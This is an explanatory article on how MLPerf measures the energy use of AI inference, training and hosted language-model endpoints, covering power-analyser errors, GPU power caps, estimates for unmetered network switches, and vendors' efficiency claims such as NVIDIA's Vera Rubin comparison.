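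Speed and power must come from the same run. Otherwise a company could run a test three times and publish the highest speed with the lowest power. The server's power management must also work without manual adjustment, and a product on sale must use power-management software that is ready for customers. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference Power Measurement Rules* (2021) also banned power management that recognises the benchmark and changes its behaviour in response.

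Reviewers receive the power logs from both runs, the speed logs, the analyser's configuration and the server's power-management settings. Power results are harder to repeat than speed results because a reviewer needs the same analyser setup and electricity supply. Even then, two servers of the same model can draw different amounts of power because their parts vary. The submitter must therefore leave the server and analyser unchanged until publication, and the 2022 rules recommend offering both for an audit if a reviewer gets a different result.

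### Why small power adapters cause errors

The ranging run doubles the time each test takes. In December 2022 a contributor to MLCommons' power software, arjunsuresh (2022), proposed letting submitters enter the ranges by hand and skip it. When another engineer tried this on a device that drew about 24 watts and 0.2 amps, some of the readings were badly wrong:

| Current range | Average reading | Readings marked valid |
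|---|---|---|
| 20 A | 24.3 W | None |
| 0.5 A | 23.5 W | All |
| 0.2 A | 22.5 W | All |
| 0.1 A | 16.0 W | All |

The software rejected the range that was much too high but accepted the ones that were too low. With the range set to 0.1 amps, the device would have looked about 50% more efficient than it was. The software put the uncertainty of that reading at 0.48%, compared with 0.63% at the correct setting, because its formula gave a smaller uncertainty for a smaller range. The 0.2-amp result is perhaps more worrying, because the range was only slightly too low and nobody would notice the error of about 4% without a second measurement.

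The fault came from the way small devices draw current. A good server power supply draws it in a smooth wave that follows the mains voltage, whereas many small adapters take it in short spikes. Engineers describe the difference with two ratios:

power factor = watts ÷ (volts × amps)

crest factor = peak current ÷ effective (root-mean-square) current

A smooth wave in step with the voltage has a power factor of 1 and a crest factor of about 1.4. For the 24-watt device, one reading gave:

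power factor = 23.85 ÷ (247.92 × 0.198) ≈ 0.49

An analyser set for a crest factor of 3 can follow spikes up to three times its current range. It probably cuts off the tops of higher spikes, so the reading comes out low. SPEC told the MLCommons engineers that the problem affected devices below 70 watts with a power factor under 0.8. Setting the crest factor to 6 made the analyser flag current ranges that were too low. Tschand and colleagues also report larger errors with power adapters under 75 watts.

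MLCommons added the manual option in February 2023, but only for testing, so official results still need a ranging run. A year later, SPEC (2024) announced an update to PTDaemon. According to Lange, the updated version detects and rejects readings with a high crest factor on several analysers. The ranging run should have prevented the worst errors before then, but small differences in efficiency between early results for low-power devices are weak evidence of real differences.

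The equipment is also less well proven on large servers. SPEC says it has tested its accepted analysers essentially on ordinary servers with one to four processor sockets, whereas the eight GPUs in a typical AI server can draw several kilowatts on their own.

### What the wall reading includes

A GPU can report its own power use at no cost, but this figure leaves out the main processor, system memory, storage drives and fans. It also leaves out the energy that the power supplies lose as heat when they convert mains electricity for the chips.

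The parts of a server other than its accelerator cards can draw a large share of its power. Cutress describes a server with five of Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 cards that handled 1,777.9 queries per second and drew 598 watts on average, or 0.34 joules per query. Each card is rated at 75 watts. If the five cards stayed within that rating, they drew at most 375 watts, and the rest of the server drew at least 223 watts, or 37% of the total. A figure based on the cards alone would have made the server look at least 1.6 times as efficient. Submitters may publish processor power as extra detail, but only the figure for the whole system is official.

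Whole-system measurement can also include power unrelated to inference, as it would on a phone. A small edge computer may have a Wi-Fi radio or sensors that the submitter can't switch off. The extra power would matter little in a large server but can distort the result for a device that draws ten watts.

The measurement excludes the energy used beforehand to load the model and prepare the data, as well as the energy used by storage servers and any cooling outside the machine. The early rules allowed only one analyser per server and excluded systems spread over separate machines. MLPerf Power now allows several analysers on one system, though this is still impractical for the largest clusters.

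### The energy measure for each scenario

The measure depends on whether a scenario tests throughput or delay:

| Scenario | Energy measure |
|---|---|
| Offline | Samples or tokens per second, divided by average watts |
| Server and interactive | The same, at the load used for the speed result |
| Single stream and multiple stream | Energy per query, in joules |

The first two rows give samples or tokens per joule, so higher is better. For tests of delay, where lower is better, Tschand and colleagues invert the energy figure, so a device that uses 0.5 joules per query scores 2 queries per joule.

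They treat the two kinds of result as comparable. This is reasonable for following trends but not for choosing a machine, because the same server will usually look much less efficient in the single-stream scenario, where it cannot process inputs in batches.

Unlike MLPerf, SPECpower tests servers at partial load. It runs a server at ten load levels, from 100% of its maximum throughput down to 10%, then measures it idle, and combines all the results into one score. MLPerf's server scenario rewards submitters for the highest load that meets the delay limit, so the power figure is for a busy machine.

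A real service often runs below full load. Suppose a server draws 6 kilowatts at full load and 2 kilowatts when idle, and its power rises linearly with load. At 20% load it would draw 2.8 kilowatts while producing a fifth of the output, so each answer would take 2.3 times as much energy as at full load. An MLPerf efficiency result is therefore close to a best case for a service with uneven demand.

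### Trading speed for efficiency with a power cap

A submitter can also improve efficiency by limiting how much power the chips may draw. Dell Technologies' *Enabling Efficient LLM Inferencing* (2024) tested this on a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, each rated at 700 watts. The server ran Llama 2 70B offline, with the stricter accuracy target, under four power limits:

| Limit per GPU | Tokens per second per watt | Joules per token |
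|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 2.530 | 0.395 |
| 600 W | 2.776 | 0.360 |
| 500 W | 2.960 | 0.338 |
| 450 W | 3.005 | 0.333 |

The last column is the inverse of the second:

1 ÷ 2.530 = 0.395 joules per token

1 ÷ 3.005 = 0.333 joules per token

At the lowest limit, the server used 16% less energy per token, or about 0.092 kilowatt-hours per million tokens instead of 0.110. MLCommons verified only the 450-watt result, which Dell had submitted to Inference v4.0. Dell measured the others later with the same published code.

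The cap works because a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and its power rises with both. The last bit of speed therefore takes the most extra power. Lowering the GPUs' limit from 700 watts to 600 cut the server's power by 15% and its speed by only 6%. The extra tokens generated at 700 watts took about one joule each, nearly three times the average at 600 watts.

At 450 watts, the server drew 32% less power but was 20% slower. Five capped servers would do the work of four uncapped ones:

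output: 5 × 0.80 = 4

power: 5 × 0.68 = 3.4, or 15% less than 4

A company that has to buy the fifth server may spend more on it than it saves on electricity. The cap is more useful when a building has run out of power, because the same supply could run 47% more servers and produce about 18% more tokens.

Efficiency also depended on how Dell set the server's power management and fans, ranging from 2.275 to 2.530 tokens per second per watt with the GPUs at 700 watts. Each figure comes from a single ten-minute run, and Dell attributes some small differences in speed to chance, so the ranking of similar settings is uncertain. The gain from capping the GPUs' power was larger and appeared under all three groups of settings.

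Dell writes that its most efficient setting "would not be realistic for an actual data center deployment". For the widest range of workloads, it recommends settings that favour performance, and it used those settings for a separate speed entry in v4.0. The same model of server can therefore have one official result tuned for speed and another tuned for efficiency, and a buyer cannot expect the best figure from each at the same time.

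### Which tests have become more efficient

Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 power measurements from 60 systems over four versions of the benchmarks. Of these, 590 came from datacenter inference, 792 from edge inference, 447 from Tiny and 12 from training. The collection is incomplete, since AIwire (2023) reported more than 2,400 power measurements in Inference v3.0 alone. Companies also chose which systems to measure. Tschand told MLCommons that the data were enough for "a first set of qualitative insights", which is a fair description of what the percentages can support.

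On older edge tests, efficiency improved at first but hardly changed over the last three versions. The speech recogniser RNN-T and BERT, a language model that answers questions about a text, reached up to four times their original efficiency, while the image classifier ResNet-50 reached only about 1.5 times. Tschand and colleagues think engineers had already made most of the available improvements to ResNet and RNN-T. Commercial interest had also moved to language models, so engineers may have put less effort into the older tests.

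For the language models GPT-J and Llama 2 70B, they report gains of more than 100 times in about a year. Dell's result makes it hard to take this as the progress of the best systems. Dell reached 3 tokens per joule in v4.0, the round that introduced Llama 2. A hundred times that would be 300 tokens per joule, and a server drawing 6 kilowatts would then generate:

300 × 6,000 = 1.8 million tokens per second

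Two years later, in v6.0, NVIDIA's rack of 72 GB300 GPUs reached only 1.13 million on the same model. The Llama 2 gain presumably starts from a much less efficient early entry. A change of units may also have contributed to the GPT-J gain, because MLPerf reported that test in samples per second in v4.0 and in tokens per second from v4.1. Tschand and colleagues estimate 69 tokens per GPT-J answer, so without a correction this change alone would look like a 69-fold gain.

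### Gains from chips, software and lower precision

To isolate the effect of hardware, Tschand and colleagues compared successive versions of one specialised chip running BERT, with the software and number format unchanged. This is the chip mentioned earlier whose efficiency rose fourfold while its speed levelled off. They give the speed gain as about 1.5 times in one passage and 1.72 times in another, with power falling to 0.38 of its original level:

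1.5 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 3.9

1.72 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 4.5

The fourfold figure fits the lower speed gain better. MLPerf had not verified these results, and they cover a single line of chips.

To measure gains from software, they compared datacenter systems that appeared in two successive rounds with the same main processor and the same number and type of accelerators. Efficiency rose in 89% of these pairs, and in 18% it rose by more than half. They also followed one edge system on ResNet-50 through four rounds. Its efficiency improved by 28% while it lost less than 1% of its speed, so its power must have fallen by about 22%. Their summary figure for software gains, "up to 28%", comes from this one system, and at least 18% of the datacenter pairs improved by more.

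Even when the hardware is the same, software may not have caused the whole gain. Dell made its server 19% more efficient by changing only the power limit on its GPUs. If a submitter lowered that limit between rounds, the gain would appear in the comparison as a software improvement. Tschand and colleagues acknowledge that configuration changes might explain why a few systems became less efficient, and such changes could also explain some of the gains. But a power cap would slow the system, so it probably doesn't explain most of the edge system's improvement.

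The comparison of number formats used two versions of the BERT test, with accuracy targets of 99% and 99.9%. Submitters could meet the easier target with 8-bit integers, but the stricter one needed 16-bit numbers until v3.1, when newer chips brought in an 8-bit floating-point format (FP8). Tschand and colleagues compared the two tests on the same hardware in the same round:

| Format used for the 99.9% test | Efficiency, as a share of the 99% test's | Energy per answer, relative to the 99% test |
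|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 50% | 2 times |
| FP8 | About 85% | 1.18 times |

Going from 50% to 85% is a 70% improvement, which is probably the source of the paper's "up to 70%" figure. It measures how much efficiency at the stricter target improved relative to the easier one. Owners of older chips could not get the same saving, because those chips would not support the new format. In a wider set of datacenter results from v3.1 onwards, systems were still on average half as efficient at the stricter target, and only three recent results clearly avoided most of that loss. For users who don't need the last 0.9 percentage points of relative accuracy, accepting the easier target saved more energy than many of the software updates did.

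### How much energy one answer takes

Tschand and colleagues also compared energy per input across tests on a large datacenter system. Classifying an image with ResNet-50 took 8.7 millijoules, while a Llama 2 70B answer took 111.4 joules, nearly 13,000 times as much. The amount of arithmetic explains most of the differences between models. However, DLRM-v2, a recommendation model, needed only 6% more arithmetic than ResNet-50 but used 2.3 times the energy. Recommendation models fetch a lot of data from memory, which takes energy that a count of arithmetic operations doesn't include.

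With an estimated 292 tokens per answer, the Llama 2 figure comes to:

111.4 ÷ 292 ≈ 0.38 joules per token

This is within the range that Dell measured, which is some reassurance that both are about right for systems of that period.

Energy per token is less useful for comparing different models. Llama 2 70B used 4.2 times as much energy per answer as GPT-J, but its answers were also about 4.2 times as long (292 tokens against 69). The two models used almost the same energy per output token, even though Llama 2 has 11.7 times as many parameters. The tests use different prompts, and the energy used to read a prompt counts towards the total but adds no output tokens. A small model that reads long prompts and writes short answers can therefore use as much energy per output token as a large one.

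## Training energy: metering part of a cluster and estimating the rest

Measuring an inference server's power takes one power analyser between the server and the wall socket, but a training run can use a thousand servers and the network that connects them. Tschand and colleagues estimate that the largest MLPerf Training systems draw about 10 megawatts. The training systems with power results draw at most 500 kilowatts.

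Metering 8,192 GPUs at the wall, in ordinary eight-GPU servers, would take 1,024 analysers. These would cost about $3 million, much less than the GPUs themselves. Access is the bigger obstacle, because someone would have to interrupt the power feed of every server, in a building that may be under tight security or full of other customers' work. MLPerf therefore lets training submitters use the sensors their cluster already has, and estimate the power of network switches that have no sensors.

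### From sensor readings to an energy figure

A submitter that wants a power result goes through these steps:

1. Each server reports its power through the operator's own monitoring system, for example over IPMI or Redfish, two standard interfaces for managing servers remotely. Tschand and colleagues recommend readings that bypass the server's main processor, so that measuring does not disturb the training.
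2. If the servers cannot report individually, the submitter may read the power distribution unit, which feeds several servers at once. Every server on that unit must be taking part in the run.
3. The submitter measures the network switches in the same way or estimates their power and documents the method.
4. It converts the readings to MLPerf's standard log format. In MLCommons' 2024 submission rules, each run has its own power folder, with one file per server and one per switch.
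5. A program takes the start and stop times from the speed log, keeps the power readings between them and adds up the energy.

The sum is:

energy to train = sum, over all servers and switches, of power × time

If a server draws 6,700 watts and reports its power once a second, each reading adds 6,700 joules to the total. The total is the energy the system used to reach the target quality, so extra passes through the data increase it.

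As in inference, the training energy figure leaves out storage servers, outside cooling and preparation. The 60-second minimum for power data also applies, so the fastest Llama 2 70B entry in v6.0, which took 24 seconds, would have needed three runs in a row to produce a power result.

### How accurate the built-in sensors are

Inference power readings may have at most 1% uncertainty. For training, Tschand and colleagues describe a requirement to document the sensors' accuracy and calibration, which is a weaker safeguard.

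Few tests of the sensors in AI servers have been published. Some supercomputers from the French company Atos have sensors on their motherboards that measure a whole server's power 1,000 times a second. *HPC HW POWER MONITORING* gives these sensors an uncertainty of ±2% and calls this exceptional for production systems, so ordinary sensors are probably worse. The 2% is a specification, not the result of an independent test.

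Adding up many servers removes only some of the error. If 64 sensors are each off by about 2% in random directions, the errors mostly cancel:

error of the total = 2% ÷ √64 = 0.25%

If all 64 sensors read 2% low, the total is 2% low too. The servers in a cluster are usually the same model with the same sensors, so a shared bias is quite possible, and reviewers could not detect it from the logs.

A simpler method is to read the power counters built into the chips. John, Nassyr and colleagues did this in *Performance and Power* to compare training on accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD and Graphcore at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. As with inference, these counters don't measure the rest of the machine, and Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* notes that memory is often a major consumer of power after the processors.

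### Networks that cloud providers hide

Switches often have poorer power monitoring than servers. In a cloud, they may also carry traffic from several customers. Tschand and colleagues report that providers often don't want competitors to learn how their networks are laid out. Without the layout, a reviewer cannot tell how many switches a job used or what share of their power to attribute to it.

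The servers can also be hard to meter separately. A power distribution unit in a shared building may supply idle machines or machines running another customer's job, which would make its reading too high.

Agusti, Caron and colleagues (2025) propose using the temperature of the main processor to estimate the power of unmetered bare-metal servers, which are whole machines rented to one customer. This may be good enough to tell a customer roughly how much energy a rented server used. It looks much less suitable for ranking AI systems, because the GPUs draw most of the power and the main processor's temperature is a poor indicator of how much they draw.

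The gap affects some of MLPerf's most prominent results. Two of the three companies that used 8,192 GPUs in v6.0, CoreWeave and Microsoft, are cloud providers.

### The first submission

The first power results for MLPerf Training came from Sustainable Metal Cloud (SMC) in the v4.0 round, Business Wire reported in June 2024. SMC is the cloud service of Firmus Technologies in Singapore, and Firmus now publishes the results under its own name. SMC's servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, sit in tanks of cooling liquid and have no fans.

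SMC took its readings at the power shelves that supply the tanks. The shelves hold rectifiers, which convert alternating current from the building into direct current for the servers. Each rectifier reports its input and output, and SMC recorded them once a second. Firmus' *MLPerf® Training V4.0* gives these results for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, with average power calculated from the other two columns:

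| GPUs | Minutes | Energy, megajoules | Average power, kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.10 | 12.13 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 5.40 | 20.64 | 63.7 |
| 512 | 2.10 | 46.57 | 369 |

These energies are for alternating current, so they include the energy the rectifiers lose as heat. They also include SMC's estimate for the network switches, which was 16.1 kilowatts for the 64-GPU run and 59.6 kilowatts for the 512-GPU run, or about 26% and 16% of the direct-current energy.

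The allowance is hard to reproduce. Firmus describes a method that assigns a job 1,610 watts per switch, scaled by the share of the switch's ports it uses. Applied literally, that comes to three switches' worth of power for 64 GPUs and 19 for 512. SMC counted ten and 37. The reviewers accepted the higher numbers, which make SMC look less efficient, so there is no sign that the company skewed the estimate in its own favor. But nobody metered the switches, and counting three instead of ten would have lowered the 64-GPU run's reported energy by about 18%, a far larger effect than a 2% sensor error.

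### Why the fastest run used the most energy

SMC's figures appear to be the source of the finding that 64 times as many accelerators used 3.8 times the energy and cut training time by 93%. The numbers match, SMC was the only company with power results in that round, and three of its employees are among the co-authors of the paper by Tschand and colleagues. From the unrounded measurements:

energy: 46.57 ÷ 12.13 ≈ 3.84 times

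speed: 29.10 ÷ 2.10 ≈ 13.8 times

average power: 3.84 × 13.8 ≈ 53 times

The rounded percentages give the slightly higher figure of 54.

If the job had scaled perfectly, 64 times the power for a sixty-fourth of the time would have left energy unchanged. In fact the large run used 4.6 times as many server-minutes (64 × 2.10 against 29.10), because the GPUs spent much of their time exchanging results. Servers that are waiting draw less power, and the average per server fell from 6.74 to 4.75 kilowatts, or about 70% of its previous level. The switches then added energy that a single server did not need. As multiples of the single server's energy:

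servers: 4.63 × 0.704 ≈ 3.26

switches: 0.64

total: 3.26 + 0.64 = 3.90

This sum is a little above 3.84 because it uses direct-current readings. The servers used most of the extra energy. Each did only 22% as much useful work per minute as the server that trained alone, but drew 70% as much power.

Going from 8 GPUs to 64 saved 23.7 minutes and used an extra 2.4 kilowatt-hours. Going from 64 to 512 saved another 3.3 minutes and used a further 7.2 kilowatt-hours. Each minute saved in the second step required about 22 times as much extra energy as in the first.

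SMC ran two other tests on both 8 and 64 GPUs. The table combines the Llama figures with Firmus' ResNet-50 results and its results for SSD, an object detector:

| Test | Speedup with 8 times the GPUs | Growth in GPU-minutes | Growth in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 5.7 times | 1.40 times | 1.46 times |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.4 times | 1.49 times | 1.70 times |
| ResNet-50 | 5.2 times | 1.53 times | 1.39 times |

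ResNet-50 lost the most GPU time, but its energy use rose the least because its power per server fell by 37%, against 13% for Llama. GPU-minutes are therefore only a rough proxy for energy, even on the same hardware.

These measurements all come from one company's cluster, and fine-tuning is a small job to spread over 512 GPUs. The energy penalty of using more GPUs should be smaller on large pretraining runs that scale well, such as NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 runs, which scaled at 97% efficiency. Firmus' *SMC publishes world-first MLPerf Training power consumption results, establishes new benchmark* (2024) reports 468 kilowatt-hours for SMC's largest job, the GPT-3 175B test, but only on 512 GPUs, so it doesn't show how energy changes with cluster size. Newer software later made that run 7% faster and cut its energy by 3.6%, to 451 kilowatt-hours. MLCommons did not verify that result. If the 7%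 refers to speed rather than run time, average power rose by about 3%.

### SMC's comparison with air-cooled servers

SMC also advertised that it had cut AI's energy use by more than half, but MLCommons' reviewers did not check that claim. According to Firmus' *Global leadership*, the reviewers verified the measurements at the power shelves, while the data-centre figures are the company's own estimates.

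No air-cooled system had a training power result in v4.0, so SMC had to assume one. SMC's *Real world impact* uses 9.5 kilowatts for an air-cooled server with the same GPUs, based on the company's experience, and assumes that it would take exactly as long to fine-tune Llama 2 70B:

air-cooled server: 9.5 × 29.1 ÷ 60 ≈ 4.61 kilowatt-hours

SMC's server: 3.27 kilowatt-hours, or 29% less

The 3.27 figure is the direct-current reading. Including the rectifiers' losses raises it to 3.37, and the saving falls to 27% if the 9.5 kilowatts was measured at the wall.

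SMC then multiplied each figure by a PUE. It used 1.10 for its own site and 1.58, the worldwide average in a 2023 survey, for the air-cooled one:

air-cooled: 4.61 × 1.58 ≈ 7.28 kilowatt-hours

SMC: 3.27 × 1.10 ≈ 3.60 kilowatt-hours, or 51% less

The saving depends heavily on the data centre used for comparison. SMC cites an average PUE of 1.44 for sites above 30 megawatts, which would reduce the saving to 46%. If both servers were in equally efficient buildings, it would go back to 29%. SMC's own PUE of 1.10 is also extrapolated to a nearly full data centre, so it is not the building's PUE on the day of the test.

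Removing the fans probably saves a useful amount of energy. A reviewed result for the same server with air cooling would show how much and replace SMC's least certain assumption.

### Who should pay for cooling

Even the reviewed figure favours immersion cooling, because the measurement includes an air-cooled server's fans but not SMC's pumps and cooling towers. SMC says its pumps and towers add 2% to the energy its tanks use, but nobody outside the company has reviewed that figure.

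Tschand and colleagues reject correcting every result by multiplying it by its site's PUE. They argue that PUE measures the building rather than the machine, so an efficient building could hide an inefficient system, and that reviewers could not verify the PUE claims of so many submitters. SMC's comparison supports their position, since much of its advertised saving came from the PUE figures.

But leaving cooling out favors liquid-cooled systems by an unknown amount, and NVIDIA's largest racks are now liquid-cooled. A reasonable compromise would be to report the energy used by pumps and other dedicated cooling equipment on a separate line, marked as measured or estimated. Readers could then see more of the difference, though the two kinds of system would still not be fully comparable, because the building has to remove the heat that an air-cooled server's fans blow out. For now, MLCommons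 requires a description of each system's cooling, and the safest comparisons are between systems cooled the same way.

### Later results

MLCommons announced that Dell submitted its first training power measurements in v4.1. Lenovo submitted its first in v5.0 (MLCommons, 2025). Lenovo was the only company to measure power in that round, so it was again impossible to compare companies.

The one widely reported number from Lenovo is almost certainly wrong. Genkina, in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, writes that fine-tuning a language model on two Blackwell GPUs took 6.11 gigajoules, or 1,698 kilowatt-hours, about enough to heat a small home for a winter. SMC's eight older GPUs needed 12.13 megajoules for the language-model fine-tuning test, about 500 times less. At a generous 3 kilowatts for a two-GPU system, 6.11 gigajoules would last for more than three weeks:

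6,110,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 2.04 million seconds, or 23.6 days

At the same power, 6.11 megajoules would take 34 minutes to use, which is a believable time for this test. The units are probably off by a factor of 1,000, in which case the true figure is about 1.7 kilowatt-hours. If more training power results were available, somebody would probably have noticed the error.

### What MLPerf could take from the Green500

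Supercomputer operators faced the same metering problem before MLPerf did. The Green500 ranks supercomputers by how much calculation they do per watt, usually on Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of equations. TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* lets an operator choose among three levels of rigour:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
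| Servers metered | At least 40 kW of them; or a tenth of the system, 2 kW or 15 servers, whichever is most | An eighth of the system, 10 kW or 15 servers, whichever is most | All |
| Network | Measured or estimated | Measured or estimated | Measured |
| Storage and other parts in use | Optional | Measured or estimated | Measured |
| Largest meter error | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Losses in power supplies, if the meter comes after them | From the manufacturer's data | From a test of one power supply | Measured during the run |

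At Levels 1 and 2, the operator scales the reading up to the whole machine. For SMC's 64 servers, at 4.75 kilowatts each, Level 1 would require meters on 9 servers, Level 2 on 15 and Level 3 on all 64.

Several rules keep operators from understating energy use. The operator must choose the servers at random rather than look for those that draw the least power. If the reading includes a part that the program doesn't use, the operator may not subtract an estimate for it. Where the rules allow an estimate instead of a measurement, the operator must use the highest power in the manufacturer's specifications. Estimates therefore tend to overstate energy use, which gives operators a reason to measure it.

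Labelled levels would be the easiest thing for MLPerf to copy. They would let readers distinguish a result based on calibrated meters from one based on sensors of uncertain accuracy and an estimate for the network. However, Level 1 is too lax for the biggest clusters, because six of SMC's servers at full load would satisfy the 40-kilowatt rule even in a cluster of 1,024.

Random sampling could also help correct sensor bias. MLPerf already collects readings from every server, so a submitter could attach accurate analysers to 15 randomly chosen servers and check their built-in sensors. If the sensors read 2% low on all 15, they probably do on the rest, and the submitter could correct the total. This seems better than scaling up the energy measured on the 15, which assumes that every server behaves alike. Large training jobs often give different servers different layers or experts, so some servers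 may draw more power than others.

The rule for estimating network power would need more adaptation. The servers in SMC's 512-GPU run connected to 38 switches, which at 1,610 watts each would draw 61.2 kilowatts, close to the 59.6 that SMC counted. The servers in the 64-GPU run connected to 20 switches but needed fewer than half of their ports. Counting all 20 switches in full gives 32.2 kilowatts, twice what SMC counted and more than two-thirds of what the servers drew. The Green500 avoids this problem because its program must run on every server in the machine. MLPerf would need a standard formula for allocating the power of switches that a job only partly uses.

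A worst-case figure might still suit cloud providers that want to keep their network layout secret. They could publish a single total for the switches and perhaps let an auditor check it in confidence. In exchange, they would have to accept an estimate that is probably too high.

Level 3 of the Green500 rules counts the energy used by fans and self-contained liquid cooling inside the machine, but does not require counting the energy used by the building's cooling plant. A system that sends its heat into the building's water supply would therefore keep the same advantage.

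## Endpoints: stating power for a language-model service

Many submitters lack the equipment and access needed to measure the power of a large cluster. In MLPerf Endpoints, the newest suite, a speed result can include a power figure that probably does not come from a meter. Version 1.0 came out in November 2026, and NVIDIA used these figures to advertise that its Vera Rubin rack generates more than ten times as many tokens per second per kilowatt as its GB300 rack.

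### Testing a service from outside

Most businesses reach a language model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In MLPerf Inference, the load generator and the model server normally run together on the submitter's system. MLCommons (2026) separated them for Endpoints, in which a client program sends requests to a web address and times the replies. The same test therefore works on a company's own servers, rented machines and hosted services.

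The client can count tokens but cannot measure how much power the machines behind the endpoint draw, so someone with access to those machines has to supply that figure.

As with the older suites, the companies that submit results also help write the rules. AMD, Google, Intel, KRAI and NVIDIA supplied the first demonstration results in March 2026, and AMD (2026) reports that it also helped define the workloads and rules.

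### A curve instead of one score

An Inference result gives a system's speed at one load. An Endpoints result is a curve, with total throughput on one axis and speed per user, which MLCommons calls interactivity, on the other. In June 2026, before v1.0, MLCommons described these requirements for a submission:

1. The submitter declares the largest number of simultaneous requests the system supports. This number sets the limits of four regions, called low latency, low throughput, medium throughput and high throughput.
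2. The client keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, known as the concurrency, and records the speed and delay. The submitter repeats this at 7 to 32 levels of concurrency, with at least one in each region.
3. Every run has to last a minimum time and complete a minimum number of requests. The completed and failed requests must add up to the number sent, so a submitter cannot quietly leave out the failures.
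4. The model has to reach a target score on an accuracy test.

The basic relation between the two axes is:

speed per user = total tokens per second ÷ concurrency

Nexithon Technologies reports Vera Rubin's performance at two loads but does not name the language model. With five requests in progress, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user, and 90% of requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens per second but only 32 per user, and 90% of requests received their first token within 9.2 seconds. A vendor advertising only the larger total would be describing a service many users would find too slow.

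MLCommons draws the curve as steps between measured points because a smooth line could suggest speeds that the system never reached. David Kanter, in Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026), said the misstatement could be 20% to 30%. However, submitters may change the batch settings and the way they split the model across chips at every point. A service whose load varies through the day would have to make the same changes while running to match the whole curve.

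### Agents as the workload

The v1.0 results that NVIDIA advertised come from tests of AI agents, which work through many steps and use tools such as a code editor or a database. The tasks include coding and business workflows. NVIDIA charted how an agent's accumulated text, or history, grew in 230 recorded sequences of steps, each with more than ten model responses. The median length of the history rose from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, although the later medians come from fewer sequences.

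A server can avoid much of the repeated work through prefix caching: it keeps its intermediate results for the history and processes only the new text. This differs from storing finished answers, which MLPerf Inference bans. Nexithon Technologies describes a test outside MLPerf by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which a server with eight GPUs ran 512 coding sessions at a time. When the server relied on the GPUs' own memory, 60% of its work on prompts repeated calculations from earlier in the session. Adding shared storage for the intermediate results multiplied output per GPU-hour by 3.7.

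The benchmark checks the agents' work during the timed runs by comparing their tool calls, and the intent behind their workflow steps, with reference values. This is a stronger safeguard than in Inference, where the load generator discards the answers in an ordinary timed run. A separate evaluation uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that the model must fix.

### Where the kilowatts come from

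In its technical post, NVIDIA uses two names for the same power figure. The main text compares throughput per kilowatt of "provisioned power", the power set aside for a system. In the footnote, NVIDIA calls the figure "operating power", which sounds more like the power the system drew during the test.

Earlier versions of the suite give little guidance on stating power. In March, MLCommons listed what readers would find behind each point on a curve, including concurrency, delay, throughput and a description of the hardware, but did not mention power. The charts it had published on the results site by June showed only speed and delay. CoreWeave's footnote to its July v0.7 result gives no power figure. The automated checks that MLCommons listed in June include none for power, so they would not have compared a submitter's power figure with a meter reading.

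The numbers themselves are better evidence. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin result used 32 of the 72 GPUs in a rack, with a power figure of 100.89 kilowatts. The GB300 result used 48 GPUs, with a figure of 60 kilowatts. Scaled up to full racks:

Vera Rubin: 100.89 × 72 ÷ 32 = 227.0 kilowatts

GB300: 60 × 72 ÷ 48 = 90.0 kilowatts

A meter reading would be unlikely to scale to exactly 227 kilowatts. Somebody seems to have multiplied a round figure for the whole rack by the share of GPUs in use. "Operating power" might then mean the power limit the submitter set for the rack, which would explain both names.

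If this reading is right, the submitter declares the power figure rather than measuring it. The figure would cover a proportional share of everything in the rack, including the main processors and the switches that connect the GPUs, but not the GPUs that weren't used in the test. It would probably exclude the building's cooling and any equipment outside the rack. That could matter for agents, because a storage system like the one in the WEKA test raises output without adding to the rack's stated power.

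All of this is much weaker than the wall measurement that MLCommons requires for power results in MLPerf Inference. The difference is easy to miss in advertising. In a companion post, Koparkar shortens the claim to "throughput per watt", the usual name for measured efficiency. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a rival benchmark, is more careful. Its *Public data API* tells users to keep measured GPU power separate from estimates based on provisioned power.

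### The Kimi K3 comparison

NVIDIA's headline figure comes from Kimi K3, an open model that, according to Kimi, has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. NVIDIA picked one point from each system's curve, with the condition that average speed per user be at least 50 tokens per second:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 32 | 48 |
| Concurrent requests | 1,024 | 48 |
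| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Average tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Wait for first token (90% of requests) | Up to 4.7 s | Up to 2.3 s |
| Stated power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |
| Status in NVIDIA's post | Provisional | Verified |

The advertised ratio follows from the throughput and power rows:

Vera Rubin: 41,414 ÷ 100.89 ≈ 410 tokens per second per kilowatt

GB300: 2,210 ÷ 60 ≈ 37 tokens per second per kilowatt

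410 ÷ 37 ≈ 11

Vera Rubin's advantage comes entirely from speed. Its stated power per GPU is about 2.5 times as high as the GB300's (3.15 kilowatts against 1.25), but each GPU generates 28 times as many tokens per second:

28 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 11

Most of that 28-fold lead probably comes from batching, which shares work among many users. Vera Rubin handled 32 requests per GPU, while the GB300 handled only one in order to stay above 50 tokens per second. At a lower minimum speed, the GB300 could run larger batches, and the ratio would probably shrink.

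The ratio also varies with the model. NVIDIA reports gains of 5 to 10 times in throughput per kilowatt across Kimi K3 and two smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It reported gains of up to 30 times in its own August test of coding agents.

The GB300 responded faster in the Kimi K3 comparison, which Koparkar describes as being "at the same response speed". Its users received tokens about 12% faster on average and waited about half as long for the first one. Because the curve contains only measured points, the comparison leaves out any extra throughput the GB300 might have delivered at exactly 50 tokens per second. A submitter that measures few points near the chosen threshold can make its older system look worse than it is.

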